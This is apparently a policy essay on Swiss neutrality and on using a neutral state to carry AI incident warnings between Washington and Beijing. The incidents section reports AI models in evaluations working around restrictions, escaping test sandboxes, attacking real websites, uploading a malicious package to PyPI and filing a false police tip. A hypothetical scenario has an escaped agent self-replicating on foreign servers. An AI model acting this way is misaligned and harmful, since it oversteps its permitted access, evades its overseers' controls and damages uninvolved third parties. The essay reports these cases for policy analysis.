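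The sanctions on Russia also led to a referendum in Switzerland. Pro Suisse, a group that campaigns for Swiss sovereignty, and members of the Swiss People's Party collected enough signatures to force a vote on writing a stricter neutrality into the constitution. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, the proposal would have barred Switzerland from joining or cooperating with a military alliance unless it was attacked or about to be. It would also have barred sanctions on states at war, except for United Nations sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. The text also called on Switzerland to use its neutrality to mediate.

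In practice, the proposal would have returned Switzerland to its 2014 policy. Céline Amaudruz, a vice-president of the People's Party, argued that the country needed "perpetual armed neutrality" to keep its credibility in diplomacy. The government, parliament and most of the larger parties opposed the initiative as too rigid, and Cassis said that "neutrality does not mean indifference". Moscow's praise is unlikely to have helped the initiative, since opponents were already calling it "pro-Russian" (New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026)).

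On 27 September 2026, 70.1% of Swiss voters and every canton rejected the neutrality initiative, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* concludes that voters backed neutrality as the government has practised it since 2022, but also that many doubted the motives of the people behind the proposal. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the Swiss think about carrying messages between enemies.

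The initiative's supporters had a serious argument about acceptance. In 2022 the Federal Council took four days to adopt sanctions it had avoided for eight years. A constitutional ban would have let a future host state rely on Swiss restraint, because no government could have dropped the ban under pressure. But both enemies must accept a protecting power, and a country that could never join sanctions, whatever one side had done, might look to the other like the bystander that Welti says the Allies resented in 1945.

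After the vote, Cassis said Switzerland would continue to decide on economic sanctions case by case (Xinhua, *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality*, 2026). Any government that accepts Switzerland as its enemy's representative therefore has to consider that Switzerland may one day impose sanctions on it.

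## Could a neutral state carry warnings about AI?

The United States and China are the leading rivals in artificial intelligence. Unlike the United States and Iran, they have embassies in each other's capitals, so neither needs a protecting power to reach the other. In September 2026 they also agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. A neutral courier would therefore matter only if two rivals had no direct line, if nobody answered the line, or if the sender of a warning wanted to stay anonymous.

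### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that a White House official and a State Department envoy led the American side, and a department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The main result came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two countries had by then gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

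Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. Just before Xi's visit to Washington that September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). His talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, covered uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

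On 25 September the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It also said that China had agreed to use the term. The Chinese State Council announced the same channel the next day, but for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. If the two sides could not agree on what to call the technology, they will probably find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident.

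Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither the threshold for using the channel nor the content of a notification was clear. A week later Bessent told Axios that he still planned to propose a notification process. In a speech on 10 November he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, as part of a dialogue meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week after the speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they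 had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The choice of officials may matter as much as the missing rules. Diplomats and security staff ran the 2024 talks, but in September 2026 the two sides discussed AI under their trade consultation mechanism, as the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He have the advantage of being able to reach their leaders quickly. But a treasury or a commerce ministry is an unusual place to report an emergency at night, such as a rogue program attacking a power station, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks that keep the channel going. The two militaries will sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News'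 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### When a direct line is not enough

The published proposals also rely on direct contact. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, June 2024) takes the Washington–Moscow hotline as its model. Before that hotline opened in 1963, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its urgent cables by a telegraph company's messenger. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that his staff could only pray the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

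In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren call for a standing body rather than just a telephone line. It would agree on definitions, share routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also runs CATALINK, a project to build a global crisis communications system that keeps working when others fail.

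There seems to be no published plan for a neutral state to carry warnings about AI. The reasoning below is therefore extrapolated from the diplomatic cases, and its numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

A direct line fails if the other side does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. In August 2022, China had cancelled a round of the maritime meetings that Godek and Elmgren admire, to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In both cases Beijing was using silence to express anger. A courier could not have forced it to reply, but a foreign ministry that refuses an American call may still receive a Swiss ambassador, because receiving one concedes nothing to Washington.

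Some rival governments have no hotline between them. If an American AI agent damaged a hospital network in Iran, Washington could send an explanation through Switzerland the same day, probably without a change to the Swiss mandate. If the damage were in North Korea, Washington could go through Sweden or the North Korean mission in New York.

The most unusual case is a warning from an unnamed sender. A government might learn by spying that a rival's AI laboratory has a serious security flaw, and want to warn the rival without revealing the spying. A courier could pass on the warning without naming the sender. Doubts about authorship, like those raised about the Iranian paper of 2003, matter less for a technical warning, since the recipient can look for the flaw without knowing who reported it.

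### Incidents that have already happened

Real cases suggest what such warnings would have to contain. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

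The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers worldwide download code. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

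In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes further cases on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. In most of these cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune reported that month, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

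If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, neither the company nor the American government would have known about the incident for weeks, and the company would have found out first. A hotline that delivers a message in two minutes would do little to shorten a two-month delay. Couriers could also face the spam filter problem, because a note from an unfamiliar sender about an unfamiliar danger may be misfiled.

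One incident has already involved both the United States and China. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this helped Beijing see how powerful the technology was. It is not obvious which government should have warned the other. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes the planned channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. Under that rule, China would have had to tell Washington that an American company was holding sensitive Chinese data. The rule also works badly for models that anyone can download and modify, because the government of the country where a model was made may not know what other people are doing with copies of it.

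### Four kinds of warning

A warning about an ongoing incident has to arrive within minutes or hours. A useful one lists the affected machines and explains how to recognise the program attacking them, so it also reveals how much the sender can see of the recipient's networks. A diplomat can say that the matter is urgent and whom to call, but cannot answer an engineer's questions and will waste time by trying.

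A flaw in software that both countries use is a different problem, because until engineers have repaired it, anyone who reads a precise description can use it to break into other people's systems, including the sender's. The sender usually has days or weeks, unless somebody is already exploiting the flaw. This is the one case where a neutral state might be more useful holding a message than delivering it immediately. It could keep the description under seal and release it to both governments when the software's maker publishes a repair. However, the maker can often do this without any government, and its engineers will need to see the description anyway.

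Warnings about a dangerous capability are the hardest to send. An American laboratory might find that a certain way of training a model makes it very good at designing pathogens, and the government might want China to avoid the method. A note that only said "be careful with biology" would be too vague to help, but a detailed one would explain how to build such a model. Even learning that the method works could help a competitor find it. Export law may also restrict such warnings. EconoTimes reports that China has proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to address the risk of the technology escaping control.

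The recipient would also have good reason to doubt a capability warning. Each country wants to be ahead, so each would like the other to slow down, whether or not the danger is real. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. A president who thinks this way will not readily believe a Chinese note about the dangers of an American model. A neutral state that only carries the note cannot reduce this doubt because, as Fey and Ramsay argue, it knows only what the sender told it. A neutral laboratory that had run its own tests could reduce it, but it would be acting as an independent expert and would need access to some of the most closely guarded AI models.

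The last kind is an assurance that something was an accident. This is ordinary diplomatic work, and an ambassador can explain it as well as anyone. The text is short and reveals nothing beyond the admission itself, though a government may find that painful to make. It needs to arrive before the other side retaliates, probably within hours. A government that had attacked on purpose would send the same words, so an assurance about an AI incident should come with evidence the other side can check, such as the logs of the test or proof that the company has shut the model down.

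| Warning | What the text gives away | How fast | Can a diplomat explain it? | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident under way | What the sender can see of the recipient's networks | Minutes to hours | Only the urgency | Mostly, by looking at the machines |
| Flaw in shared software | The means to exploit it | Days to weeks, or hours if someone is using it | No | Yes |
| Dangerous capability | How to reproduce it, or at least that it is possible | Weeks | In outline | Only by building or testing something dangerous |
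| Assurance of an accident | An admission of responsibility | Hours | Yes | Only if evidence comes with it |

The ability to check a message matters more for warnings about AI than for most of the messages Switzerland has carried. In 2003, Washington had no direct way to check what Khamenei intended. When a warning concerns an incident or a flaw, engineers can inspect the server, so the recipient can largely ignore whether the sender is sincere.

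### One note, sent three ways

Imagine an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. A mistake in the network settings lets the agent out, as in Anthropic's cases, and it takes over 14 servers at a cloud company in China. It runs there on a small AI model that anyone can download, so its developer cannot stop it by cutting a connection. The American company notices at 12:20 p.m. in Washington, which is 12:20 a.m. in Beijing. By 1 p.m. the government has approved this note.

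| Field | Entry | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Note 1, 1:00 p.m. in Washington; next update at 3:00 p.m. | Nothing |
| Sender | The office that authorised the note, with a digital signature | Who handles such incidents |
| Event | An AI agent from an American company's test is running on servers in China without permission | That the company lost control of it |
| Timing | Left the test at 7:30 a.m.; company noticed at 12:20 p.m. | How long nobody noticed |
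| Location | The network addresses of 14 servers | Which Chinese servers are easy to break into |
| Behaviour | Guesses passwords and copies itself; has deleted nothing so far | The agent's skills |
| How to stop it | Fingerprints of its files; advice to disconnect the servers and keep copies of the disks | Some of the company's tools |
| Cause | A mistake in the network settings; nobody ordered it | An admission |
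| Still unknown | Whether there are copies elsewhere | The limits of the sender's information |
| Request | Confirm receipt and name an engineer | Nothing |
| Contact | A direct number for the company's engineer on duty | A person worth spying on |

If the direct line works, an American duty officer sends the note to a Chinese one, and within perhaps 15 minutes two engineers are talking. No other route lets the Chinese side ask immediately whether the agent can survive a restart. But no third party witnesses the exchange, so if the two governments later disagree about when the warning arrived, each has only its own records.

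Now suppose the courier is one that reads the note, such as Switzerland. The American embassy gives the text to the foreign ministry in Bern, where it is 7 p.m. The ministry sends it to its embassy in Beijing, where someone has to wake a diplomat, who has to find a Chinese official willing to receive him in the middle of the night. The official then has to get the note translated and passed to people who understand it. Three hours would be fast for all this. The Swiss could help, for example by noticing that the sender forgot to include a contact number, and they could later testify to the time of delivery. But they would also learn which Chinese servers are easy to break into, and somebody might miscopy a network address. Nobody could guess a missing digit in an address the way a typist can guess a misspelt word, as Ruth Leonard did in 1945.

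A courier can also carry the note sealed, using public-key encryption. The Chinese office publishes a key that locks messages and keeps the only key that unlocks them secret. The Americans lock the note with the published key, and the Swiss carry a file they cannot read. The Americans' digital signature proves that they wrote the note and that no ambassador added anything to it. The Swiss can keep a hash of the locked file, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one character. If there is a dispute, they can use it to prove which file they delivered and when.

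The Swiss would not need to understand a sealed note, and they could forward it electronically to a Chinese duty office. Two hours might be enough, most of it spent finding the official with the key. But the Swiss could not spot a missing field, and they might raise false hopes about a message they cannot read, as Stucki did in August 1945.

The table assumes that 14 servers are infected when the note leaves Washington and that the number doubles every hour, so after *t* hours there are 14 × 2^*t*.

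| Route | Time until a Chinese engineer can act | Servers infected by then | What the courier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line, answered | 15 minutes | 17 | – |
| Courier, sealed note | 2 hours | 56 | Who wrote to whom, and when |
| Courier who reads it | 3 hours | 112 | Everything |
| Direct line, unanswered until 9 a.m. in Beijing | 8 hours | 3,584 | – |

The courier is clearly worse than a direct line that works, but far better than one that nobody answers. The sender can use both at once, with the same number on each copy so that nobody mistakes them for two incidents.

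The best note for a courier would probably have two parts. An open page, which an ambassador can read aloud and explain, would contain the event, the cause and the request. A sealed annex would contain the addresses, the file fingerprints and the engineer's number.

The case would be much harder if the agent had copied its company's most advanced model onto the servers in China. Sending the note would then show the Chinese government where to find one of America's most valuable pieces of software, and the advice to keep copies of the disks would be absurd. An American official might prefer to say nothing and try to delete the model remotely, which would mean breaking into Chinese servers a second time.

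### Would the sender admit it?

Even in the easier version of the case, the government has to decide whether to warn at all. Suppose that a warning under its own name does it 3 units of harm, through embarrassment and demands for compensation. If it keeps quiet and the Chinese trace the agent to the United States, the incident looks like an attack and the harm is 10 units. If the chance of being traced is *r*, silence does 10*r* units of harm on average, so the government will warn only if *r* is above 30%.

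The government could also send the warning through a courier who conceals its name. Suppose this does 1 unit of damage, because the Chinese may guess the sender. If they later trace the agent, the government can show good faith by asking the courier to confirm who sent the warning, which limits the further damage to 4 units. The damage from an unnamed warning is then 1 + 4*r*.

| Chance of being traced | Silence | Unnamed warning | Named warning |
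|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

With these numbers, the government does best to send an unnamed warning when the chance of the agent being traced is between about 17% and 50%. But the courier changes whether China gets a warning only when that chance is between 17% and 30%. Below that range the government keeps quiet, and above it the government would have sent a warning even without a courier. This narrow gain disappears if the recipient can easily guess the sender, and when an agent with American tools turns up in China, there are few possible senders. The same arithmetic suggests that China could get more warnings without a courier by becoming better at tracing agents.

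### What the agreement would have to contain

A neutral state could not be a protecting power between the United States and China as long as both keep their embassies open. The three governments would need a separate agreement on good offices for it to carry warnings about AI. Between the United States and Iran, or between the United States and North Korea, the governments involved could add the same terms to an existing mandate.

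The agreement should name the people at each end, with deputies and telephone numbers, and include one technical and one political office on each side. A warning would fail if it reached a trade official who could not disconnect a server, as the American messages of March 1980 failed in Tehran. Names go out of date, so the parties would have to confirm them every month and send test messages. The operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline test it every hour.

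Somebody must be on duty at all times, and the agreement should set deadlines for confirming receipt of a message and for delivering it. Fifteen minutes to confirm and an hour to deliver would be demanding but possible for a small team. The team should work from the neutral state's capital and use embassies only as a second route, since an embassy may have to close in a crisis.

The courier would need a few engineers, even if it carries only sealed annexes. They would maintain the encryption, check that the open page has all its fields and help the receiving official open the file if needed. They should be free to ask the sender about a gap but should not fill it themselves. An ambassador who wants to add an opinion should put it on a separate sheet under his own name.

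The rules on copies would need the most care. The courier could keep the hash, the times and the open page, and delete the sealed file once the recipient confirms opening it. The neutral government would have to bar its intelligence service from the system by law and let inspectors from both sides examine the equipment. After the Crypto AG affair, a Swiss promise of discretion would not be enough by itself. Inspection would not be enough either if the courier chose what the inspectors saw, so the two rivals should supply the encryption software themselves, in a form that each can read.

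The agreement would also have to say what the courier may do if it learns of a danger to itself. For example, a note might describe a flaw in software that both Swiss and Chinese hospitals use. A strict rule of silence would require Switzerland to leave its own hospitals exposed, but an exception would give it a reason to read the notes. Sealing the annex avoids this dilemma because the Swiss would not know what it contained.

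### Who could do it

Switzerland has the most experience, and it has embassies in both Washington and Beijing. It hosted the 2024 talks and is planning an international AI summit in Geneva. But the two governments are less certain to accept it than its record suggests. Russia refused Switzerland as an intermediary in 2022 because of Swiss sanctions, and China might ask what Switzerland would do in a crisis over Taiwan. US tariffs have already shown that Washington can put pressure on Bern.

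Singapore may be the stronger candidate for carrying warnings between the United States and China. Its officials work in English and Chinese, which would remove one source of delay and error, and it hosted the meeting between Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018. In 2025 it brought together AI researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. But American warships use its port, it depends heavily on trade with both countries, and it has no history as a protecting power comparable to Switzerland's.

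| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Long experience; host of the 2024 talks | Sanctions policy; Crypto AG; exposed to American tariffs |
| Singapore | English and Chinese; working ties with both sides | Depends on trade with both; American naval presence |
| Pakistan | Carried messages between Washington and Beijing in 1971; active mediator in 2026 | Close to China |
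| Qatar | Recent practice in carrying proposals | Large American base; within range of a war in the Gulf |

Washington and Beijing need not agree on one state. Each could choose its own, as Washington and Tehran did, and they could send a copy of every note through each. If each state failed to deliver one note in ten, for unrelated reasons, both would fail on only one note in a hundred. Twice as many people would handle the notes, which is another reason to seal the annex.

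Unofficial talks on AI already take place in neutral countries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes meetings there on AI in national security between American experts and a centre at Tsinghua University. The participants could test a courier arrangement in an exercise before any government committed to one, and they might find that their three-hour estimate is far too low.

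### Objections

Neutral states are usually too slow to carry warnings about incidents already under way. A program that spreads in minutes will have finished before an ambassador can deliver a message. A diplomatic courier is useful in such cases only as a backup, and even then the recipient's own engineers will probably notice the attack first. But an assurance that an incident was an accident only has to arrive before the recipient's government decides how to respond, so a delay of a few hours is often acceptable.

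A rival could also send false warnings. By urging a country to disconnect its servers, the rival might easily cause the damage it claims to be preventing, and the country's reply might reveal how good its defences are. A signature proves who sent a note, but not that the warning is true. The recipient can protect itself by taking only steps that would do little harm if the warning were false, such as inspecting the servers before disconnecting them. It can also confirm receipt without reporting what it found.

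Spies would target the courier's office because it would hold information about the worst accidents of two great powers. Sealing the annexes would leave less to steal, but a record of when messages were sent would still be valuable. An observer who saw ten urgent notes from Washington in one week would conclude that something had gone badly wrong in an American laboratory. The courier could hide such patterns by sending dummy files at regular intervals.

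A neutral state would not make companies find or report what their models have done any sooner. Anthropic's two-month delay happened within one country, even though the company was cooperative and the police department wanted to know. Governments that want early warnings from abroad would first have to require them at home, and a laboratory may be slower to report if it expects the report to reach a foreign rival.

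The last objection is that a backup may weaken the direct channel. Officials who know that a courier is available could feel less pressure to answer the telephone, and a government that wants to show its anger could insist that everything go through Singapore. Washington and Tehran have relied on intermediaries for more than four decades, and this has not obviously brought direct contact any closer. Washington and Beijing could reduce the risk by letting the courier act only after the direct line has gone unanswered for half an hour, with exceptions for unnamed senders. In the worked case, that rule would result in about 23 more infected servers if the note were sent sealed.
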